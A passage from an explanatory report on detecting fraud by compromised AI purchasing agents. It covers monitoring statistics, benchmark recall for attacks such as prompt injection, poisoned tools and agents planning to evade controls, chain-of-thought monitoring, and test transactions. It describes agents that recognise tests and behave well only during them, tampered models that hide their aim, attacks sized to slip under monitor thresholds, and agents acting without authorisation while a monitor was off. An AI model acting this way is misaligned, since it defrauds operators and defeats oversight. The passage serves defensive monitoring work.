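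A thief may retire or change jobs, but a false bank account in a compromised agent's memory stays there until someone removes it. The time taken to catch human frauds can therefore understate the time needed to catch a compromised agent. Suppose that only a third of frauds are ever caught, half of those within 12 months, and that the rest escape because the thief stops first. If frauds are caught and thieves stop at constant rates, a fraud that never stopped by itself would take a median of 36 months to catch.

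A different method comes from ecology. Suppose researchers catch 50 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the next catch has marks, the pond holds about 200 fish, so the first catch took a quarter of them. Ormosi (2014), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied this idea to 588 firms that the European Commission caught in cartels between 1985 and 2009, some of them more than once. Galano and García Oré report the resulting estimate as a 10 to 20 percent chance of detection. The method's weakness is that a firm that has already been fined may be more careful than other firms, or the Commission may watch it more closely.

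Davies and Ormosi estimated how much harm cartels do rather than how many there are. On cautious assumptions, undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels account for at most a third of the total. That share is close to the estimate for corporate fraud, but it comes from simulations and depends heavily on their assumptions about undetected cartels.

### Seized money and mismatched trade records

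Estimates for criminal money are much lower. Europol's *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023) estimates that authorities in the EU seized an average of at least €4.1 billion a year in 2020 and 2021. Earlier estimates of the yearly profits from nine criminal markets ranged from €92 billion to €188 billion, so authorities seized between 2.2 and 4.4 percent. Europol concludes that the true share is below 2 percent because even €188 billion is too low. However, it warns that no fully reliable figures on criminal proceeds exist.

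Worldwide estimates are similarly low. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seize and freeze much less than 1 percent of illicit money (UN News, 2011). In its November 2025 guidance on recovering criminal assets, FATF still described the share that authorities confiscate as very low.

Authorities may detect more than 2 percent of laundering, because seizure comes after detection and often fails. The money may have left the country by the time a judge signs the order. If the bicycle maker discovers a false payment after a month but recovers nothing, it has still detected the fraud. Seizure rates are better evidence of how rarely victims and governments get money back than of how often laundering is detected.

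Economists also look for hidden schemes by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. If Taiwan records an export of levers worth €30,000 and the Netherlands records the same levers as an import worth €45,000, someone may have moved €15,000 with a false invoice. But a gap can have many innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values usually don't, and goods that pass through a third country may appear under the wrong origin or destination.

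This comparison also misses the bicycle maker's overpriced order, because the front company and the agent would both declare €45,000 and the two countries' records would match. Even a perfect comparison would only measure how much trade people misdeclare. Calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how much of that trade the authorities had caught.

None of these figures is a sound detection rate for trade-based laundering or sanctions evasion, and prosecutions can't provide one either. Bauer and Bromley report that few export-control cases in the EU have ended in a successful prosecution, and that several member states have little or no experience of investigating them. A country may therefore have no cases because it has no smugglers or because nobody is looking for them.

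### What FATF's 16 percent measures

In June 2025 FATF reported that only 16 percent of the countries it and its partner bodies had assessed were highly or substantially effective at applying the UN's financial sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That figure is a share of countries, not a detection rate.

The figure counts countries rather than schemes. Assessors rate how well each country's system works, but a country with a good rating might catch 90 percent of evasion schemes or 20 percent. Each country also counts equally, although far more trade may pass through a large country than a small one. The rating doesn't cover sanctions that a single government imposes, such as the American ban that Unicat violated.

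The 16 percent is still bad news for anyone relying on the authorities to expose a hijacked agent. Evaders can choose to send goods and money through countries with weak controls.

### Does an operator look harder than a bank?

One could object that these estimates are too pessimistic for a company that is losing its own money. A bank that processes a suspicious payment is handling a client's money and has thousands of other clients to watch. The bicycle maker has only one purchasing agent to watch and a strong incentive to recover its own €30,000.

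A victim's motivation to catch a scheme helps only if the victim can see that something is missing. Victims of corporate fraud and cartels lose their own money, yet most of that fraud and harm seems to go undetected. Shareholders can't see the real accounts, and a cartel's customers don't know what the price would have been without the cartel.

The objection is therefore strongest for redirected supplier payments, phantom shipments and emptied wallets, which soon leave someone without money or goods they expect. Operators probably catch nearly all of these schemes eventually, so the one-third estimate would be far too pessimistic here.

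The objection is weaker for overpriced orders, especially when the markup is small. It seems reasonable to start by guessing that operators eventually catch a third of small markups, though nobody has measured the share.

It fails when an outsider uses the operator as cover, because the operator has no loss to investigate. In that case, a bank may well look harder than the operator, since anti-money-laundering law requires banks to watch for suspicious payments even when no client complains.

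## What automated monitoring catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate

A small markup on brake levers can go unnoticed for years because the price still looks plausible. Software can check every price an agent pays, which no clerk has time to do. But if it flags every slightly high price, it will raise more false alarms than the staff can check. A monitor's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate, the share of honest transactions or sessions that it flags.

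### A running score for overpriced orders

Suppose prices for the levers on legitimate orders average €6 with a standard deviation of 15 percent, so about two-thirds lie between €5.10 and €6.90. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a single price exceeds a limit. The bicycle maker would have to set the limit at about €9.35 to get only one false alarm per 10,000 orders. A front company whose prices average 15 percent too high would exceed that limit only about once in 300 orders.

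A monitor that remembers earlier orders does much better. The standard method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), comes from quality control and dates from 1954. It keeps a running score, which each order raises or lowers a little:

new score = old score + d × (x − d ÷ 2), or zero if the result is negative

x is how far the price lies above €6, and d is the overcharge the monitor is set to detect, both in standard deviations. For a 15 percent overcharge, d is 1. A price of €6 lowers the score by 0.5, a price of €6.90 raises it by 0.5, and a price of €7.80 raises it by 1.5. The score keeps falling back towards zero when prices are honest, but repeated overcharging raises it until it passes the alarm threshold.

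Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the theory of such scores, which gives a simple approximation for the delay:

delay in transactions ≈ ln(average transactions between false alarms) ÷ information per transaction

The information per transaction measures how different overcharged prices look from honest ones. If prices follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), it is

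information = overcharge² ÷ (2 × standard deviation²)

With one false alarm per 10,000 orders, the monitor must accumulate about 9.21 units of information, the natural logarithm of 10,000, to detect an overcharge. A 15 percent overcharge gives 0.5 units per order, so the monitor catches it after about 18 orders. A 3 percent overcharge gives only 0.02 units per order and takes about 460 orders to catch. At one order a week, detection takes four months for the larger overcharge and almost nine years for the smaller one.

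Because of the logarithm, the operator can reduce false alarms with fairly little extra delay. Cutting them to one per 100,000 orders would add about five orders to the delay in catching a 15 percent overcharge, but 115 for a 3 percent overcharge.

The approximation is too pessimistic about small overcharges. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that a more detailed formula becomes exact as the change shrinks. The table applies both formulas to the bicycle maker's €30,000 orders, with results from the detailed one in the last column.

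| Overcharge | Delay, simple formula | Delay, detailed formula | Total overcharged before the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 percent | 18 orders | 15 orders | €68,000 |
| 3 percent | 460 orders | 217 orders | €195,000 |
| 0.5 percent | 16,600 orders | 2,300 orders | €346,000 |

The patient thief takes less per order but more in total. This hardly matters for an agent that orders levers once a week, because 2,300 orders would take 44 years. An agent that places 500 orders a day would reach that number in less than a week.

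A CUSUM score changes only when an order arrives, so it works equally well however fast orders come in. Some other monitors use scores that decay with time, which can cause serious errors. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) replayed 20 recorded runs of coding agents through a monitor whose score had a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor got stuck in constant alarm when actions were a second or less apart, and never raised an alarm when they were 150 seconds or more apart. A CUSUM score raised identical alarms at every speed. An operator that upgrades to a faster agent could therefore break a monitor that uses time decay without noticing.

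### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that honest prices follow a bell curve, with only about one in 740 more than 45 percent too high. If honest prices vary more than that, false alarms will be much more common than one in 10,000.

It also assumes that prices are independent. When aluminium becomes more expensive, every honest supplier charges more for months, and the score climbs as if they were all front companies. The bicycle maker could reduce this problem by scoring the gap between each price and the current market price. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for monitoring language models, whose outputs also depend on what came before.

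Finally, the operator has to tune the monitor to a particular size of overcharge. If it is tuned to 15 percent, any overcharge below 7.5 percent lowers the score on average. It would then need roughly 900 orders to catch a 3 percent overcharge, about four times as many as a monitor tuned to 3 percent. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) predicts the same kind of stall when a monitored system drifts in an unexpected direction. An operator that accepts some extra false alarms can run several scores side by side, each tuned to a different overcharge.

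Improvised monitors can perform much worse than these formulas suggest. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested the common practice of comparing recent data with a baseline after every new observation and raising an alarm at the 5 percent significance level. This produced false alarms on 67 percent of unchanged data streams in one dataset and 75 percent in another, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

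An attacker who knows how the monitor works can do more damage. Ramtin and colleagues study an attacker who knows the false-alarm target and chooses a change small enough to suit that target. The detection delay then grows in proportion to the interval between false alarms, rather than with its logarithm. Demanding ten times fewer false alarms would therefore give this attacker about ten times as long before detection. For the bicycle maker's monitor, the most lucrative overcharge is about 0.5 percent, the last row of the table, and even that figure assumes a monitor tuned to look for an overcharge of that size.

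The attacker could also change front companies every few months. If the monitor keeps a separate score for each supplier, each new company starts at zero.

### Agentic Commerce Bench

The most relevant test of monitors on paying agents is *Agentic Commerce Bench* (September 2026). Srivastava and Paul (2026) simulated agents that buy online services through x402 and tested whether their own detectors could spot 20 kinds of fraud and misuse. Both work at Gordon AI, an agent payments company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Their results are easier to believe because they mostly reflect poorly on their detectors.

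They set the simulated prices from a catalogue of 1,647 real service operations and the payment behaviour from 1,068 real settlements. The honest traffic is deliberately messy:

- Each agent has its own spending limit, between 2.5 and 12 times its typical payment, so no fixed amount separates honest payments from excessive ones.
- Honest prices move. In 14.6 percent of honest purchases the price is more than 15 percent above the quote, and in 4.8 percent it is more than 45 percent above.
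- One payment in five fails. Agents retry 70 percent of the failures, and 65 percent of those retries pay twice.

The bell-curve assumption fits the price movements poorly at the extremes. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percent would put 15.9 percent of prices more than 15 percent too high, which is close to the benchmark's figure. But it would put only 0.13 percent more than 45 percent too high, and the benchmark has about 36 times as many. The CUSUM monitor for brake levers would raise far too many false alarms on this traffic.

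Srivastava and Paul set the alarm thresholds using only honest sessions, each a series of actions by one agent, so the detectors couldn't adapt to the attacks in the test. They allowed all the detectors combined to flag at most 10 percent of honest training sessions for review. Seven detectors that each flagged 10 percent would together have flagged 47 percent. On new honest traffic, the detectors flagged 6.5 percent, and two repetitions with fresh agents gave 7.6 and 7.2 percent.

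The table shows recall, the share of attack sessions that the detectors flagged.

| Attack | Type | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False identity | Rule violation | 100 percent |
| Retry farming (getting the agent to pay again) | Genuine seller takes too much | 100 percent |
| Duplicate request | Rule violation | 96 percent |
| Payment over the agent's limit | Rule violation | 90 percent |
| Payments that creep upwards | Evasion | 89 percent |
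| Planning to evade controls | Agent misbehaves | 72 percent |
| Action differs from stated intention | Agent misbehaves | 59 percent |
| Payments split to stay under a limit | Evasion | 53 percent |
| Drip pricing (adding charges in stages) | Genuine seller takes too much | 43 percent |
| Obeying an injected command | Agent misbehaves | 38 percent |
| Poisoned tool description | Agent misbehaves | 35 percent |
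| Unusually rapid payments | Rule violation | 11 percent |
| Payee substitution | Rule violation | 6 percent |
| "Service laundering" | Evasion | 6 percent |
| Price discrimination | Genuine seller takes too much | 6 percent |
| Silent downgrade (full price for a cheaper service) | Genuine seller takes too much | 4 percent |
| Overcharging | Genuine seller takes too much | 3 percent |
| Purchase outside the agent's field | Rule violation | 3 percent |
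| Rotating payees | Evasion | 0 percent |
| Phantom fee | Genuine seller takes too much | 0 percent |

The detectors do no better than chance on the bottom eight, because they flag honest sessions at least as often. Srivastava and Paul included the silent downgrade as a control, since nothing in the benchmark's data could reveal it.

Of the eight schemes, the two that matter most to the bicycle maker are payee substitution, which sends a payment to the wrong account, and overcharging, as with the front company's overpriced lever. The simulated overcharges run from 15 to 70 percent, which overlaps with honest price movements, and the detectors allow prices up to 45 percent above the quote. Catching more overcharges would mean refusing about a fifth of honest traffic. But the 45 percent limit doesn't fully explain the 3 percent, because almost half of the overcharges would exceed that limit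 if they were spread evenly over their range.

The high scores are less impressive than they look. Detecting a false identity only requires comparing two names. The detector that catches retry farming also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an honest agent had accidentally paid twice. It therefore detects double payments without distinguishing theft from error, though an operator would want to know about both.

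The detectors caught more attacks when they were allowed more false alarms. They caught 26 percent of all attacks with a false-alarm limit of 1 percent, 44 percent with a limit of 5 or 10 percent, and 69 percent with a limit of 20 percent.

The detectors flagged one of 36 overcharging sessions, two of 35 payee substitutions, 16 of 30 split payments and 22 of 23 duplicate requests. These detection rates are rough because there were only about 30 sessions of each attack, and Srivastava and Paul give a margin of error of 19 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the detectors caught duplicate requests more often than overcharging, but not to show whether the rates for overcharging and unusually rapid payments differ.

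The real data behind the simulation are also narrow, coming from six agents, one of which made 81.6 percent of the payments. Srivastava and Paul matched their prices to the service catalogue partly to avoid copying that agent's habits. More x402 data would not necessarily have helped. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on one blockchain and found that 85 percent moved money within a single wallet or a group of linked wallets, so a monitor trained on this traffic would mostly learn the patterns of people paying themselves.

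Ogunsusi's simulation looks much more encouraging. The system detected 72 percent of compromised agents and escalated only 1.03 percent of legitimate payments. But payment size was the strongest predictor, so the simulated attacks probably involved unusual amounts. The system might therefore miss an attack that changes the payee but not the amount. Even at that false-alarm rate, only about 27 percent of escalated payments were fraudulent, because fraud made up less than 1 percent of all payments.

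### From a flagged session to a delay

Agentic Commerce Bench measures whether detectors flag a session, not how long a scheme lasts. Estimating a delay from recall requires assuming that every harmful session has the same independent chance of being flagged and that a reviewer recognises the fraud at the first flag. The average wait is then 1 ÷ recall, or about one harmful session for duplicate requests, two for split payments, 17 for payee substitution and 33 for overcharging.

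The last two numbers aren't very useful. The detectors also flag an honest agent about once every 15 sessions, so a flag isn't evidence that the agent is overpaying. A reviewer who has cleared the agent several times may well clear it again.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If a seller always charges 30 percent too much and the detectors tolerate 45 percent, the hundredth session is no more likely to raise an alarm than the first. The overcharge then continues until something else exposes it, such as a random audit, so the delay could be far longer than 33 sessions.

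A running score could do better on repeated overcharges because it combines evidence from many sessions, but the benchmark doesn't show how much better. Srivastava and Paul scored each detector with and without its memory of the agent's earlier sessions, and the results were the same to three decimal places.

Other tests suggest that monitors catch more when they consider an agent's actions together. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study of agents that drift towards safety violations such as mishandling sensitive data, compared two monitors on 72 recorded runs. One checked each step for dangerous keywords and caught 17 of 38 violations. The other estimated where the whole sequence was heading and caught 36, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, with false alarms on four of 34 safe runs. In one case from *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), an agent finished its task and then carried on with plausible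 extra steps that were suspicious enough to raise an alarm only when taken together.

How early such a monitor can warn depends on whether the agent's behaviour changes before the harm begins. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulated financial agents and compared a monitor of general behaviour with one that watched only for prohibited actions. At similar false-alarm rates, the behaviour monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps, compared with 12 for the other monitor. But the simulated agents always changed their harmless behaviour before the harm began. With a false account number in the bicycle maker's vendor file, there would be no such warning, because the agent would behave normally until it paid the wrong account.

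### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. An operator can monitor this text, known as the chain of thought, as well as the payments. For four of the attacks in Agentic Commerce Bench, the reasoning contains useful evidence:

| Attack | Reasoning only | Transactions only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeying an injected command | 35 percent | 5 percent | 38 percent |
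| Planning to evade controls | 72 percent | 0 percent | 72 percent |
| Action differs from stated intention | 52 percent | 13 percent | 59 percent |
| Poisoned tool description | 35 percent | 4 percent | 35 percent |

The agent's reasoning is the better source for these attacks, but it contains no evidence of the other 16. If someone swaps the payee after the agent has decided to pay, for example, the reasoning will still accurately describe the payment the agent intended. Srivastava and Paul leave the reasoning scores for those 16 attacks blank, which is fairer than recording a zero. The reasoning results are weaker evidence than the transaction results because the benchmark's 758 reasoning texts include only 51 distinct ones.

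Detection and false-alarm rates also depend on the reasoning monitor. Garak, a widely used security scanner, found none of the four attacks. It looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and it recognised one that Srivastava and Paul supplied as a check. But an agent that plans to split a payment into three to avoid a limit isn't using a jailbreak. In the same comparison, a language model judge caught 26 percent of the attacks but also flagged 13.3 percent of honest reasoning. A simpler pattern matcher caught 20 percent with no false alarms.

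Other research supports giving monitors access to a model's reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors did much worse when they saw only a model's actions. In several examples, the clue that had influenced the model appeared openly in its reasoning but not in its final answer. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a tool that combines reasoning records with logs of the agent's actions. It detected 97.34 percent of prompt injections in two sets of 300 logs and usually identified where the malicious text had entered. The tool works on past logs, so it would be most useful to an operator deciding what to repair.

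Monitoring can also scan the documents and tool results that reach the agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that such detectors' false-alarm rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to more than 90 percent. One detector flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages but 30.1 percent of the tool outputs in one test. Acting on those flags would have stopped 69.1 percent of honest tasks. An operator should therefore test a detector on its own agent's traffic before letting it block anything.

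Reasoning monitors are slow compared with transaction checks. In tests reported in *The Agent Knew* (2026), one call to a reasoning monitor took 33 seconds, longer than the agent's own turn. The monitor needed at least four times as much computing as the agent, and more than 40 times as much for some types of model. Reading the model's internal state directly took microseconds, but only an operator with access to that state can do it. A 33-second check is no obstacle to a €30,000 order of levers, but running the monitor on a stream of tiny payments could easily cost more than the purchases.

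How much a compromised agent's reasoning reveals probably depends on how the outsider took control. No test has compared all the attacks, so the next table is a judgment based on how each one works.

| How the outsider gained control | What the reasoning would probably show |
| --- | --- |
| Command hidden in a quote | Often the command, or a sudden change of plan |
| False note in memory | An honest-sounding reference to the supplier's "new" account |
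| Altered tool description | Sometimes the false instruction |
| Tampered model | Possibly nothing, if the attacker trained it to hide its aim |
| Stolen credentials | Nothing, if the thief pays without using the agent |

The false note is hard to catch because the agent has no bad intention to reveal. It is following what appear to be the operator's own records. A monitor would have to detect that the account number came from an unreliable source.

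Reasoning may also become less useful to monitors as models change. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found monitors were substantially less able to use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The model can do more tasks without writing out reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes. Google DeepMind also calls its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible. Both companies publish results for monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both, but they use different tasks and measures, so an operator can't use the results to choose between their models.

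Even a good monitor has to be running to catch anything. Davies and Bearman describe a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation while OpenAI's reasoning monitor wasn't running. They report that OpenAI said the monitor would probably have caught this activity.

### When a review costs more than the payment

Most of these monitors ultimately send cases to a person for review. The median of the real payments behind Agentic Commerce Bench was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assume that one human review costs $1.00, or 143 times that. The $1.00 is a guess, and a low one if the reviewer has to phone a supplier. But even at ten cents per review, running the detectors would cost 1.3 times as much as all the payments they protect.

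The problem disappears as payments get larger. The table changes only the median payment and keeps the $1.00 review and the benchmark's error rates. The cost includes fraud that the detectors miss.

| Median payment | Total cost, compared with the payments protected |
| --- | --- |
| $0.007 | 7.2 times |
| $0.05 | 1.2 times |
| $0.50 | 30 percent |
| $5.00 | 22 percent |
| $500 | 21 percent |

Costs and payments are roughly equal at a median of $0.05. For large payments, nearly all of the remaining cost comes from missed fraud. More than a fifth of the benchmark's test sessions contain an attack, so the 21 percent is not a forecast for a real company.

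Operators of agents that make tiny payments can afford human review if they review the agent instead of each payment. A running score works well for this. At one false alarm per 10,000 payments of $0.007, the operator would spend $1 on a review for every $70 of purchases, or 1.4 percent. The operator also has little reason to rush to catch small overcharges, since a seller who charges 15 percent too much would need about 950 payments to take an extra dollar.

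For the bicycle maker, even a €50 review costs little next to a €30,000 payment, but the clerk's time is scarce. If an agent made 500 payments a day and the monitor flagged 6.5 percent of the honest ones, the clerk would have about 32 false alarms to clear every day. At ten minutes each, that would take more than five hours. At Ogunsusi's rate of 1.03 percent, it would take less than an hour.

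## Audits, test transactions and reconciliation inside the company

A monitor that scores every payment can easily raise more alarms than a clerk can clear. Auditors instead check a few transactions closely, without announcing which ones in advance. An operator can check its purchasing agent the same way. The operator can also use checks that are impossible with a clerk, such as planting fake orders every day or verifying that the agent's software is unchanged.

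### Shorter frauds at companies with surprise audits

For its 2026 survey, ACFE asked investigators which controls the victim had in place when the fraud happened. The median fraud lasted half as long at companies with surprise audits as at companies without them.

| Control | Share of victims that had it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise audits | 44 percent | 8 months | 16 months |
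| Proactive data monitoring | 49 percent | 9 months | 16 months |
| Management review | 71 percent | 10 months | 18 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | 27 percent | 8 months | 12 months |
| Hotline | 73 percent | 12 months | 17 months |
| Code of conduct | 88 percent | 12 months | 18 months |

The survey also covers how each fraud was discovered. The next table compares the 2026 results with those in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024*.

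| How the fraud came to light | Median duration, 2026 | Median duration, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance | 6 months | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring | 7 months | 6 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months | 9 months |
| Internal audit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Tip | 12 months | 12 months |
| Management review | 12 months | 14 months |
| Accident | 12 months | 18 months |
| Confession | 14 months | 21 months |
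| External audit | 18 months | 18 months |
| Notification by the police | 24 months | 24 months |

The same three methods were fastest in the 2024 and 2026 editions. Surveillance was also the fastest in the 2014 edition, at nine months, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The figures for confessions and accidents changed a lot between 2024 and 2026, probably because few frauds are discovered that way.

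The three fastest methods exposed only about a tenth of the frauds in 2026. A method can have a short median because it catches frauds early or because it misses the ones that last longer. Reconciliation may expose a duplicate payment within weeks, but it could run for years without exposing an overpriced order. If that fraud later came to light through a tip or by accident, it would be counted there instead. The eight-month median for reconciliation therefore describes only the frauds that reconciliation can catch.

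### Is it the audit or the company?

ACFE says only that controls are "associated with" quicker detection, which doesn't mean they cause it. Frauds were a third shorter at companies with a code of conduct, for example, even though a code of conduct doesn't itself detect fraud.

Company size could explain this. Companies with fewer than 100 employees suffered 22 percent of the frauds in the survey. Of these small companies, 57 percent had a code of conduct, compared with 95 percent of larger ones, so the companies without a code were mostly small. If frauds lasted 20 months on average at small companies and 10 months at larger ones, size alone would produce the gaps in the last column, even if no control made any difference.

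| Control | Larger companies that had it | Small companies that had it | Actual medians, with and without | Averages from size alone, with and without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code of conduct | 95 percent | 57 percent | 12 and 18 months | 11.4 and 17.1 months |
| Management review | 79 percent | 41 percent | 10 and 18 months | 11.3 and 14.4 months |
| Data monitoring | 58 percent | 17 percent | 9 and 16 months | 10.8 and 13.6 months |
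| Surprise audits | 52 percent | 16 percent | 8 and 16 months | 10.8 and 13.3 months |

The figures of 20 and 10 months are invented, but they reproduce almost all of the gap for the code of conduct and less than a third of the gap for surprise audits. So size is probably not the only reason frauds are shorter at companies with surprise audits.

Companies differ in other ways too. The median fraud in banking and financial services lasted eight months, and banks tend to have many controls at once. Executives' frauds also last much longer than ordinary employees', and an executive who is stealing can cancel an audit.

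About half of the victims had data monitoring, but automated monitoring exposed only 3 percent of all frauds, or roughly 6 percent of those at companies that had it. That is too few to cut the median from 16 months to nine. Monitoring may have helped indirectly, for example by giving internal auditors a reason to look, but much of the gap must have another cause. ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) found that 82 percent of organisations used some form of data analysis against fraud.

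The comparison could also make a good control look worse than it is. If a surprise audit exposes a ten-year fraud that nobody would otherwise have found, that long case is counted in the group with surprise audits.

Surprise audits probably shorten frauds, though by less than half. The benefit may be smaller for a compromised agent, because fear of an audit may stop an employee from stealing but can't deter an agent misled by a false note in its memory.

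Mandatory holidays may be easier to adapt for AI agents. They expose fraud because someone else does the job for two weeks and notices what is wrong. An operator could give its agent's work to a second agent with an empty memory and compare their choices. This would expose a false note in the first agent's memory, but not a false account number in a vendor file that both agents read.

### The average wait under repeated checks

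Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, derive a formula for how long repeated checks take to expose an attack. ("Byzantine" means that a compromised component may misbehave in any way.) Suppose the attacker corrupts a share a of all actions, and a check that meets a corrupted action recognises it with probability q. One check then catches the attack with probability aq and misses it with probability 1 − aq. If the operator makes m independent checks per cycle, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − aq)^m, so

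average delay = cycle length ÷ (1 − (1 − aq)^m)

Suppose the bicycle maker checks four of its agent's transactions every day, the attacker corrupts 1 percent of them, and the checks recognise every corrupted transaction they meet:

1 day ÷ (1 − 0.99⁴) = 1 ÷ 0.0394 ≈ 25 days

The bicycle maker would catch 70 percent of such schemes within 30 days, but one in 100 would go undetected for almost four months, far longer than the average.

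The next table changes one number at a time. The last column assumes an agent that makes 500 transactions a day.

| Change | Checks a day (m) | Share attacked (a) | Recognition (q) | Average delay | Corrupted transactions before detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 4 | 1 percent | 100 percent | 25 days | 127 |
| Twice as many checks | 8 | 1 percent | 100 percent | 13 days | 65 |
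| Ten times as many checks | 40 | 1 percent | 100 percent | 3 days | 15 |
| Worse checks | 4 | 1 percent | 50 percent | 50 days | 252 |
| More cautious attacker | 4 | 0.1 percent | 100 percent | 250 days | 125 |
| Greedier attacker | 4 | 10 percent | 100 percent | 3 days | 145 |

Doubling the number of checks helps about as much as doubling the chance that each check recognises an attack. So an operator whose reviewers approve half of the bad transactions they see could train those reviewers better instead of hiring more.

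The cautious attacker goes undetected ten times as long but corrupts almost the same number of transactions. When aq is small, that number is roughly the agent's daily transactions divided by mq, regardless of the share the attacker corrupts. Caution therefore brings in hardly any extra money unless the attacker targets only the largest payments.

An agent that makes more transactions needs more checks. With four checks a day, an agent that makes 20 transactions a day would complete about five corrupted ones before detection, while one that makes 500 would complete 127. Checking a fixed share of transactions avoids this problem.

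Laws and colleagues tested the formula on a service that registers AI agents and decides which of them may communicate. They made the service corrupt 30 percent of requests and ran a cycle of checks every 15 seconds. The number of detections matched the formula's prediction. This is weak evidence that the formula works for real thieves, because the simulated attacker struck at random across all users, as the formula assumes.

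An outsider who wants the money for the brake levers would corrupt every payment to one supplier and none to the other 99. If those payments are 1 percent of the total, the formula still works for checks on randomly chosen real payments. But it fails if the company runs its four daily tests with invented suppliers, because the false note never affects those tests and they would all pass, however long the company kept running them.

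### When an agent can recognise a test

A test transaction is a planted order or payment whose correct handling the operator knows in advance. The bicycle maker could plant three kinds:

- an invoice for levers that nobody ordered, which the agent should refuse
- an email that appears to come from the Taiwanese supplier and gives a new bank account, which the agent should pass to a person
- an ordinary invoice from the same supplier, which the agent should pay into the account on file.

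The third matters because the first two would not expose a false note about the supplier's account. Software between the agent and the bank would have to stop the planted payment before any money left.

Tests are easier to judge than real transactions because the right answer is known, so q can be close to 1. But the formula also requires that the agent can't tell a test from a real transaction. If it can, it may behave well during every test and steal the rest of the time, so the tests never catch it and the average delay has no limit. If the agent recognises a share r of the tests, the chance that one test catches the attack falls from aq to aq × (1 − r). An agent that recognises nine tests in ten would increase the 25 days to 250.

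A perfect test record would then be worse than no record, because the finance director might relax the other controls.

Laws and colleagues advise auditors to use the same software as ordinary users, avoid special accounts, use realistic timing and vary when and what they test. A purchasing agent has more clues that it is being tested. It might notice that a supplier has no website, that the goods never arrive or that the payment never appears on the bank statement. If it keeps notes between jobs, it could learn from earlier tests how to spot new ones.

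Whether a test transaction exposes a compromised agent depends on how the outsider took control. An agent with a false note in its memory will probably make the same mistake in a test. A tampered model may be harder to catch, because whoever altered it could have trained it to recognize tests and behave normally during them. If a thief takes money using stolen credentials and leaves the agent unaltered, the agent will still pass every test.

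Audits of completed transactions largely avoid this problem. If the operator picks payments at random after the agent has made them, the agent can't know which ones to handle properly. But by then the money has gone, and the auditor has to work out what the agent should have done, which is hard when the only thing wrong is a slightly high price. An operator would do well to use planted tests for clear rules and random audits for everything else.

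### Matching four records of one purchase

Reconciliation checks every purchase instead of a sample. The three-way match compares the order, delivery and invoice. Adding the bank statement shows whether the company paid the right amount to the right account, and only once.

If the outsider has also changed the account number in the vendor file, the file will match the bank statement. The operator therefore needs a copy of the file that the agent can't edit, and should get the statement from the bank and the stock count from the warehouse without going through the agent.

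Laws and colleagues also built a monitor that reconciles records continuously. It gives each request an identifier and follows two logs in parallel, one of requests and one of database changes. The monitor raises an alarm if a request has no matching change within 100 milliseconds, or if a change has no matching request. It caught every attack the researchers injected.

Laws and colleagues set the 100-millisecond window from the distribution of normal delays, so that it allows for them. Purchases need much longer windows. Suppose half of all legitimate container shipments arrive within 35 days and about two-thirds take between 29 and 43 days. If delays follow the log-normal distribution that Laws and colleagues use, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, the operator would have to wait about 56 days to limit false alarms to one legitimate shipment in 100.

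The table compares monthly with nightly reconciliation. A discrepancy goes unchecked for an average of 15 days with monthly reconciliation and half a day with nightly. The times run from the harmful payment to the alert and assume that the company pays for goods on the day of loading.

| Scheme | First useful record | Monthly | Nightly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying one invoice twice | Payment ledger, same day | 15 days | Half a day |
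| Paying an account that isn't in the vendor file | Bank statement, next day | 16 days | 1.5 days |
| Phantom shipment, if someone asks the carrier | Carrier's booking record, next day | 16 days | 1.5 days |
| Phantom shipment, if everyone waits for the goods | Missing delivery, after 56 days | 71 days | 56.5 days |
| Overpriced order from a colluding supplier | None of the four | Never | Never |

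Nightly reconciliation can catch a compromised agent much sooner when the record it needs already exists. For a container at sea, phoning the carrier saves far more time than reconciling more often.

These delays are much shorter than the eight months in ACFE's survey. If the victims reconciled monthly, half of the frauds that reconciliation exposed had gone undetected through about eight monthly closes. Some victims may not have reconciled the relevant account at all. Thieves also tamper with the evidence. In ACFE's 2026 survey, 39 percent of frauds involved forged physical documents, 28 percent involved forged electronic ones, and in 7 percent someone had forced or altered a reconciliation. An agent that does its own reconciliation could also tamper with the evidence.

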